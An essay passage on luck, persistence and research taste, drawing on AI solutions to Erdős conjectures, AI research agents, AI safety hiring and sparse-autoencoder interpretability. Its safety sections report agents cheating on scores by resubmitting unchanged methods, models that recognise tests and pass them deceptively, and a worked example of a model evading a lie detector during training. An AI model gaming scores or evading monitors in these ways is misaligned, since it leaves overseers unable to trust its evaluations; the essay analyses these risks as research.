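A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The gap probably reflects ability, because Astra solved the same two conjectures every time Epoch reran it on them. Without those reruns, a difference of two could easily be luck.

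The budget for Astra was accidentally too large because Epoch didn't yet know Astra's prices and used those of a cheaper model. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that result because it had cost $405.

Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and solved five conjectures:

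| Problem | Subject | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | When a network must contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
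| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts on these 61 conjectures, or about 7%. The successes fell on only five conjectures, and ten of the 14 were on problems 74 and 126. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the successes would have fallen on about 13 conjectures, so success depended far more on the conjecture than on the attempt.

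The Q model of scientific careers would count all of this variation as luck because the system's ability never changed. But this luck differs from a coin toss, since the system solved the same problems every time. Records of human careers can't separate these two kinds of luck because a mathematician solves a given problem only once. If 61 equally able people had each picked one of these conjectures, the ones who picked conjectures 74 and 126 would have succeeded and might have looked like geniuses. It would be hard to credit them with good taste in problems, because Bloom had chosen all 68 for their apparent difficulty and one of them was solved in a $47 attempt.

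Persistence within an attempt mattered a great deal, but only on some problems. On problem 126, Astra would have failed all four times with a limit of $150 and succeeded all four times with a limit of $250. On most of the other conjectures, spending several times as much achieved nothing. Repeated attempts mattered most for problems 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have failed.

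Three failures don't show that a conjecture is out of reach, though. If Astra had a 10% chance on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row 73% of the time. The budgets and set-ups also varied, which may explain some of the difference between attempts.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by a model it had not released, and grouped them into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of several famous conjectures. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough.

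The 9% obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 isn't a success rate, because some families contain only partial solutions and OpenAI may have left out solutions it considered minor. It is also unclear who chose the problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. If it did, it may have favoured questions it could answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

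OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most intensive consumer service. It also says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland considers this unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the computing used on each problem.

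The checking is far from complete. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A Lean proof removes most doubts about the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

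Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written in November, describes mathematicians around the world still trying to digest the release.

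Bloom's list is a better measure of what changed, because he chose the problems before OpenAI published anything. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the test, shows that someone had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. That is a quarter of the list, compared with 3% in the official run. The obvious explanation is a more able model, but more attempts may also explain part of the rise, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it made on each conjecture.

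### Neglected problems and famous ones

Bloom used to object to treating Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress, because they vary so much in difficulty and in how much work people have put into them. Many of those that AI systems solved early on were obscure and needed only simple variations on well-known techniques. These problems had probably stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them.

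That explanation doesn't work for the more recent results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem on which mathematicians had written many papers. Problem 1 on Bloom's list dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two are one example, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller than that of {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

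A famous problem can still have a short solution. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. It says that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links must contain every tree on *k* points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the *n* points in any order and count how many later points have a link to the first one. Over all possible orders, a network with *m* links gives a total of

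2*m*(*n* − 1)!

Astra then showed that if the network is missing at least one tree on *k* points, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing the total and this bound by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, so a network with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree on *k* points.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Counting something in two ways is a standard technique, so mathematicians presumably had the tools to find this proof decades ago. This is evidence against the idea that problems get solved as soon as the necessary tools exist. It better supports strategy as an explanation, because the hard part seems to have been finding the right thing to count.

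The test may exaggerate how often short solutions exist, because a system also has to write its proof in Lean, which favours conjectures with elementary proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance conjecture as an example. The original solution took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. A system with a $300 budget could hardly have finished the Lean version, even if it had found the argument.

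Erdős had expected both of the conjectures that Astra disproved to be true. Perhaps people neglect to look for counterexamples when they believe a conjecture, whereas Epoch's test accepted either a proof or a disproof. But two cases are too few to show that this is why the problems stayed open.

AI systems may also be good at combining recent ideas. After OpenAI's August announcement, experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results, both among the most exciting, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it can take experts a long time to work out which solutions contain a significant new idea.

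AI systems do much better on difficult research questions that someone has already solved. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each, and expert referees accepted at least one solution to seven of them. That is a far higher rate than two in 68, though the tests aren't directly comparable, since First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs and counted a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it. But its contributors had also chosen only problems with short proofs, which nobody can do with problems that are still open.

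### Agents that left their best ideas too soon

Mathematicians usually know when they have proved a conjecture, but most researchers must also decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of problem, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model has seen.

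An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for the model and further credits for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers graded one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing computers that kept crashing. Their early hypotheses were also similar to those of the original researchers. They did worse at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small or badly designed experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of the $3,000.

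The agents then kept working too long on what was left. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft over many rounds of review, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have considered starting again.

Negative results from the small experiments were a poor reason to give up. Suppose, for illustration, that an idea is 50% likely to be right, and that a weak experiment gives a positive result 30% of the time if the idea is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. After a negative result, the idea is still 42% likely to be right. If the experiment instead gave a positive result for a correct idea 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the figure to about 10%. The agents treated weak experiments as if they were strong ones, although they had money left for better tests.

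This suggests that an AI system can be good at carrying out research and still lack research taste. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked judgement, lacked creativity, or got stuck on an early conclusion. They also note that they tested only two questions, and that the graders knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem is probably not specific to Claude.

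### A hundred and fifty tries against one

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it could measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to tackle ten ways AI models misbehave, such as deceiving people or telling them what they want to hear. They chose widely studied failures that a model in public use could plausibly show.

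Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. An agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see each other's methods and scores. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

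A model that rose from 60% to 80% on a test would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero unless a method improves results on every test. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. These methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

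But the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150, while people had submitted about four ideas per failure. Even if the agents' methods and the human ideas were equally good on average and varied in the same way, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about one for the best of four. People also couldn't revise their ideas, which hurt their scores because an idea that greatly improved three tests but slightly worsened a fourth would get zero. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison of people and agents, and that choosing the best of so many noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are.

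They also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't help. Expert judgement about where to start may matter little when an agent can try something else half an hour later. All the agents had also read a survey of earlier research, which may have covered much of what the experts would have told them.

Trying a wider range of methods didn't seem to help either, since the variety of the agents' methods stayed about the same or fell slightly while their scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score.

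The same model therefore failed at two open-ended research questions and succeeded at ten problems with clear scores. The standards differed, since a method can beat an untested idea without being worth a conference paper. But feedback probably explains much of the contrast. Chen's agents found out every half hour whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to judge that for themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by AI agents could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice when nobody can easily check the work.

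### Why people may be different

Repeated runs of an AI system, each started afresh, can show how much luck there is in a single attempt, but not how failure changes a person. A mathematician who has failed twice remembers what went wrong, and may also be tired, worried about her job or tempted by another problem.

Copies of one system also resemble each other more than people do. If Astra can't solve a conjecture, a hundred more copies may fail for the same reason, whereas a hundred mathematicians have read different books and learned from different teachers. The copies' attempts do vary, though. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's four proofs of problem 126.

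AI systems also have different strengths from human mathematicians. An AI system has read far more than any mathematician, so the burden of knowledge affects it much less. People have already failed to solve the open problems on Bloom's list, which makes the list a good place to find arguments that people tend to miss. So a conjecture that is easy for Astra may be very hard for an equally able person.

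AI systems are also changing the conditions in which people work. In a comment that Willison posted in September, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would make it harder for them to build on each other's work.

None of these three tests measured whether an AI system can find a question worth asking. Bloom chose the Erdős problems, the two NeurIPS papers supplied the questions for another test, and Chen's team picked the alignment failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

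## How AI safety's open problems differ from the ones studied

Finding the right question is an even larger part of the work in AI safety than in mathematics. The field's central problem is how to make an AI system that is more capable than people do what its makers intend. Researchers disagree about how to state that problem precisely and about what would count as solving it. The findings about Olympiad contestants, grant applicants and physicists came from fields with an agreed test of success, feedback, stable problems, plenty of time and long records. AI safety has these only in part:

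| Finding | Condition it relied on | Does the condition hold in AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Gaule: Olympiad scores predict careers in mathematics | Experts can tell good work from bad | For proofs and engineering, yes. For claims that a system is safe, mostly no |
| Wang and colleagues: near misses who stayed wrote more hits | Ten years of citations are a fair measure of success | Doubtful, because the field is young and may not have ten years |
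| Yin and colleagues: people who reuse enough past work keep improving | Each failure brings a score or comments | Only on tasks with a measurable target |
| Sinatra and colleagues: Q is fairly constant | Scientists publish for 20 years in an established field | No |
| Bergal: half of conjectures are still open after 117 years | The statement of the problem stays the same | Rarely |
| Hill and colleagues: large moves between fields lower impact | Newcomers compete with established specialists | Partly, because specialists are few |
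| Kitcher: a field gains when people try different approaches | Everyone would recognise a solution | Partly |
| Chen and colleagues: AI agents beat untested human ideas | Agents get a score every half hour | For well-known failures, yes |

### Why passing a test proves so little

A checked proof settles a conjecture, but good behaviour in tests doesn't show that an AI system is safe, because the system may have worked out that it is being tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a system that understands its situation can choose what people see. Watching its behaviour then can't establish what it is trying to do.

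Suppose a model is 50% likely to be safe, and a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. If an unsafe model passes 30% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to 76%. If an unsafe model usually recognises tests and so passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 51%, and ten independent passes only to 63%. The passes are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones.

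Training can make the problem worse, because a more dangerous model can get a better test result. Paul Christiano, who leads a small theory group called the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave three lectures on AI risk in November 2026. According to the summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current methods produce models that seek high scores, and models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

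The problems are also less stable than a conjecture such as Fermat's, whose statement hasn't changed since the seventeenth century. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion, one participant calls many of the field's mathematical problems either ill-defined or too hard to make progress on. One example is the counterlogical, a claim about what would follow if some mathematical truth were false, such as if seven weren't prime. No such case exists to study, so someone has to argue philosophically for what properties a counterlogical should have before anyone can prove a theorem about it. The participant adds that a version precise enough to solve may no longer have much to do with AI.

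### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Some safety tasks do resemble the problems in the earlier studies. The automated researchers that reduced known kinds of misbehaviour had fixed tests to improve on, and engineers at AI companies often have similar ones. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, says these engineers have to, for example, reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. A company can measure all of these. The earlier findings about ability and feedback probably apply fairly well to this work.

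Other tasks have no score. A researcher can't find out this year whether she has correctly predicted how a much more capable system will behave, or chosen the right dangers to prepare for. If Nanda is right that people learn research taste from feedback, they will develop taste in these problems very slowly.

Many tasks fall between the two, because they have a score that stands in for something nobody can measure. Suppose a model lies in 10% of its answers and a detector catches 80% of the lies, so researchers detect lies in 8% of answers. They then train the model until that figure falls to 1%. If the detector still catches 80% of the lies, the model now lies in about 1.3% of its answers. If the model has learned to evade the detector, which now catches only 10% of the lies, the model still lies in 10% of its answers. The researchers would see the same drop from 8% to 1% in both cases.

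Yudkowsky thinks this distorts the whole field. He writes in MIRI's essay that nearly everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed, and that the field couldn't recognise real progress if it happened. He offers no data for these claims, and work on measurable tasks may produce tools for the ones that can't be measured. But the incentive he describes also exists in biomedicine, where scientists mostly choose projects they expect to be able to publish.

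Some researchers want to make more of the field checkable. Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, describes today's practice as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping there if it behaves for long enough. According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he would prefer controlled tests in which a model can't take certain actions until other conditions are met. He admits this is much easier said than done.

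### Whether brilliance carries over

Olympiad scores predict success in mathematics, but Yudkowsky doubts that such brilliance is much use in AI safety. He argues in MIRI's essay that people who excel in fields with "tight feedback loops" may do less well without them. They also chose fields where others could easily see their ability, which may not be where the world most needed them. He adds that they probably lack whatever quality the work requires, because that quality is rare.

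He concludes that nobody can pay such people $5 million each and expect great work. The recruits wouldn't know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad. He concedes that very talented people have a better chance than someone picked at random, especially if they are in their twenties, interested, and have done the reading.

His argument from rarity is his weakest, because a quality that is rare overall can still be much more common among exceptional mathematicians. Suppose one person in 10,000 has it, and an eminent mathematician is fifty times as likely to have it. A programme that hired 30 eminent mathematicians would then have about a 14% chance of including at least one who has it. At $5 million each, the programme would cost $150 million and would probably fail, but some funders would accept those odds for a problem they consider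 this important.

Yudkowsky would put more hope in promising to pay people large sums after they produce good work. Someone would still have to recognise good work, which he says the field can't do. Paying afterwards helps only if the value of a result becomes clearer with time.

Colbourn (2023), in *Recruit the World's Best for AGI Alignment*, proposed almost exactly what Yudkowsky had dismissed. He suggested offering about $5 million to Fields medallists, or anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would choose, to spend a year working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He accepted that great achievements depend partly on luck and that excellence in one field may not carry over to another, citing Michael Jordan's failure to become a top baseball player. But he thought people with great achievements were still a better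 bet than people without them, and that someone should test the idea.

Colbourn also argued that a lone genius was more likely to solve alignment than climate change. He wrote that a new energy source still has to spread around the world, whereas a few key people could accept an alignment proof and apply it to the first powerful system. This assumes the solution is a proof and that those people would recognise it, which Yudkowsky doubts. By the time Colbourn published the proposal, he had become less hopeful. He had looked privately for a prestigious organisation to run it and found none, and he now thought a worldwide halt to developing human-level AI was more urgent.

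A cheaper version is now under way. Tsimerman, who also won two Olympiad gold medals (Znews, *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân*), first announced that he would join OpenAI. In September 2026 he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*). The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). That is at most about $330,000 each if 30 come. The first semester starts in January 2027, so there are no results yet.

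Yudkowsky doubts that eminent mathematicians will choose theorems that make AI systems safer. Nobody doubts that they can prove theorems about AI, so good theorems from the institute won't refute him. Abram Demski, a theorist who has supervised trainees at MATS, similarly warns that a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are useful. He rates a trainee's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, though he can't mean a strict product, since he also says that someone with almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit.

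Participants in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* disagree about whether anyone can hand AI safety's open problems to newcomers. One thinks it isn't feasible to point newcomers to the parts that matter, and says that even three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced wouldn't come close to a solution. Another has written a survey for mathematicians and released more than 100 pages of AI-generated open problems in eight research agendas. If the first participant is right, newcomers will mostly solve the problems that are easiest to write down.

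### What employers look for

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, first half of 2024) draws on 31 interviews by MATS with senior researchers, funders and others about whom they want to hire. It sorts researchers into three rough types. Connectors, such as Christiano, link theory to experiments and use their own models of the problem to choose what to test. Iterators, such as Nanda, run many experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute mainly by managing people and projects and by communicating.

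Yudkowsky's argument applies mainly to connectors, because iterators create the quick feedback they need. Most employers in 2024 also wanted iterators. AI companies had long lists of experiments to run. Small organisations usually already had one connector, the founder, and wanted people to test the founder's ideas. As organisations approached 20 staff, they mostly needed amplifiers. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

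The interviewees disagreed about how to recognise a connector in advance. A few thought a measure of general intelligence or a score on the CodeSignal programming test would be enough. Most trusted long conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks. Yams and colleagues think iterators are easier to spot, and say that when two people get the same CodeSignal score, the faster one is the stronger iterator.

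Several employers had also noticed that people with strong vision and taste tend to be worse at compromise. The two skills may really conflict, or the pattern may be collider bias, if either skill is enough to get someone considered for a senior post.

John Teichman updated the findings for MATS with 23 interviews in late 2025. Employers now said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them directly, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. They valued this above credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors routinely give their students high praise. Employers are careful because they have few senior people to supervise a recruit who turns out to need help.

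Some employers told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. Both could be right if employers need more than three months to identify people who can set their own direction but only four weeks to find people who can carry out an existing plan.

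Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. Teichman describes his report as a summary of impressions rather than a quantitative study. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, he replied that nobody had formally checked.

Yudkowsky and these employers disagree most about whether experienced safety researchers can recognise good work. The employers think they can, at least after working with someone, and Colbourn's panel depends on the same assumption. If Yudkowsky is right, a trusted reference may show only that a candidate resembles people already in the field. References also favour people with the right contacts, just as equally able Olympiad contestants did better if they came from richer countries.

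### What predicts good safety research

Nobody has published evidence that any test, credential or reference predicts who will solve a hard problem in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors rate the fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

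MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, an unsigned working analysis, compared applicants' CodeSignal scores with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The scores predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had about zero correlation with mentors' ratings.

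Selection could produce much of this apparently strong evidence against the test. About 2,200 people applied for the tenth cohort, according to MATS, so around 5% got in. Suppose CodeSignal scores have a correlation of 0.3 with research performance among all applicants, and MATS admits exactly the best 5.5% by performance. Among those admitted, the correlation would fall to about 0.12. With 120 fellows, random variation could easily hide a correlation that small. Selecting partly on the score can lower the correlation further, as with the GRE and physics doctorates. The analysis shows that CodeSignal is little help in ranking admitted fellows, but the test may still be useful for screening applicants.

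All the information in the applications explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The analysis summarises this as under 25%, which is true of the average but not of the last two cohorts. The figures could also be too high if the analysis fitted many features to few people. With 120 fellows, 20 useless features would appear to explain about 17% of the variation.

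The evidence from work outside the programme is thinner. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared a combined application score with performance on an outside work test for 87 applicants. The score predicted selection but not test performance. With so few applicants, only a correlation above about 0.21 would be distinguishable from chance, and the analysis describes the comparison as under-powered.

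In a 2025 survey of its alumni, MATS reported that 50–80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, but alumni who had stayed in the field were probably more likely to answer. Respondents credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills. In an earlier MATS survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment work, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Neither survey shows what these people would have done without the programme.

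Better data would require following the applicants MATS rejected as well as those it accepted. MATS already has some of the necessary records. Its *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* links applications to a list of 584 alumni entries with counts of papers and citations. MATS also reports that in the winter of 2023–24, mentors thought 77% of 56 scholars could write a first-author paper for a leading conference and 16% could found a research organisation. Somebody could now compare those judgements with what the scholars did.

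For a stronger study, MATS could fill 20 of the 120 places in each cohort by lottery among everyone who passes a basic screen. After five cohorts it would have 100 lottery fellows with a wide range of scores, enough to detect a true correlation of 0.3 about 86% of the time. It could record mentors' forecasts at the end of the fellowship, then ask judges several years later to rate each person's best work without knowing the person's name, test scores or mentor. Some judges should come from rival schools of thought, so that fellows don't score well just for agreeing with their mentors. The study would still miss work whose value nobody has recognised by then.

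### Newcomers from other fields

The pivot penalty gives mathematicians and physicists some reason to be cautious about moving into AI safety. The rush into COVID research, which showed the same penalty, is perhaps the closest parallel. But AI safety has far fewer specialists than the thousands virology had in 2020, so a newcomer competes with fewer people who have much more experience in the field.

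The penalty probably depends on the kind of work. According to yams and colleagues, amplifiers move into the field fairly easily because management is much the same everywhere. Iterators may need six months or more to retrain. Hiring connectors from outside is nearly impossible, because the best preparation for thinking about AI safety is having spent a lot of time doing so. Colbourn disagrees and expects a field without established methods to be quick to enter because there is less to learn. He may be right that there is less to read, but newcomers also have to learn, without a textbook, which questions are worth asking.

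Some newcomers have unusual strengths. Tsimerman made his name partly by using an idea from mathematical logic to make progress in algebraic geometry, so he has already applied a method far from the field it came from. Staying in one's old field has also become less attractive. A statistician who visited ARC in the autumn of 2026 said AI systems were solving in hours problems he had expected to work on for years, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*. If a mathematician's old problems may soon be solved, changing fields could be worthwhile even with a large penalty.

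But newcomers to AI safety can also do harm, which is rare in mathematics, where a failed attempt on a conjecture wastes little except the mathematician's time. Safety research can speed up the development of dangerous systems, and Colbourn considered this a significant risk of his own plan. The opening post of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* raises the concern that leading mathematicians are joining AI companies without having thought about the dangers at all, and suggests it would be easier to talk them out of joining than to turn them into safety researchers.

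### Long projects and a deadline

Wiles could spend eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem because it would still be worth proving at the end. Many safety researchers think they have much less time. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he thinks science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects it to get neither. Christiano expects much faster AI progress within a year or two, and thinks AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 (Christiano and Wiblin). Professional forecasters are far less worried and put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, according to Antena 3.

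Suppose a researcher can spend eight years on one project with a 50% chance of a result worth 15 points, or do eight one-year projects, each with a 60% chance of a result worth one point. Each year there is some chance that it becomes too late for any unfinished work to help:

| Yearly chance that it becomes too late | Expected value of the long project | Expected value of the short projects |
|---|---|---|
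| 0% | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The long project is clearly better without a deadline and clearly worse if the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year. But this assumes that the small results are useful on their own. If only a complete solution would prevent a disaster, as Yudkowsky believes, a short deadline makes the long project less likely to succeed without making the short ones more useful. AI systems could also shorten the long project. If they cut it to four years, it would be worth 3.1 points even at a 20% yearly chance, though they would presumably speed up the short projects too.

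ARC has chosen a long project, which Christiano describes as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. Antena 3 reports that ARC has only eight employees, including Mike Winer, who gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 and believes he is working on the last important mathematical problem of his life.

A deadline also weakens the case for switching approaches. After four failed years, the mathematician in the earlier stopping example had a new idea that was about as likely to be sound as her old method. Suppose the new idea takes a year to learn, and she must spend all her remaining time on one of the two. With ten years left, either choice gives her a 26% chance of success. With two years left, her chance is about 10% if she stays and 6% if she switches, so she should stay.

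Losing one researcher also matters more when time is short. In the earlier example of researchers who each need 20 years on average, losing one of ten lowers the chance of solving the problem within five years from 92% to 89%, while losing one of two lowers it from 39% to 22%. In mathematics, losing one of the two would probably just delay the proof, but in AI safety the solution could come too late to use.

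## Interpretability and scalable oversight: one approach cut back, one reworked

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then gave them lower priority in March 2025. Researchers working on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, ran into a serious obstacle in 2020 and have been redesigning the method since. Both groups published their reasons, so we can apply the earlier advice about leaving an approach to their cases.

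### What sparse autoencoders were meant to deliver

As a language model processes each word, it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. The individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list, *x*, as a weighted sum of directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant. Each direction *d* should stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weight *f* measures how strongly that concept is present. The autoencoder has a great many directions, but for any one word nearly all the weights are zero. Researchers train it to reproduce *x* as closely as possible while using few directions. They don't specify the concepts in advance, so it may find some that nobody had thought of.

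The DeepMind team hoped this would give them a readable version of any activation, as they recall in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thinks many people hoped for more and saw the method as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model is computing.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the directions with, so researchers measured how closely an autoencoder reproduced the activations for a given number of directions. The DeepMind team found designs that did better on this measure, but couldn't say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They write that they learned little about their main question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the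 method.

### Losing to a simpler tool

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team eventually tried a task from outside interpretability, detecting harmful user requests. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a single weighted sum of all the activations, fitted to labelled examples. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful directions to ignore accidental features of the training examples and so handle unfamiliar prompts better.

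They used Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and an unfamiliar set had 3,850 from different sources. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The jailbreaks in the unfamiliar set had not appeared in training.

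The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one direction from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 directions, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

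The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these clues, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without the autoencoder, given more time.

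Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same idea on many datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. The group had published more favourable results a few months earlier, and called the new ones "substantially more negative" in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

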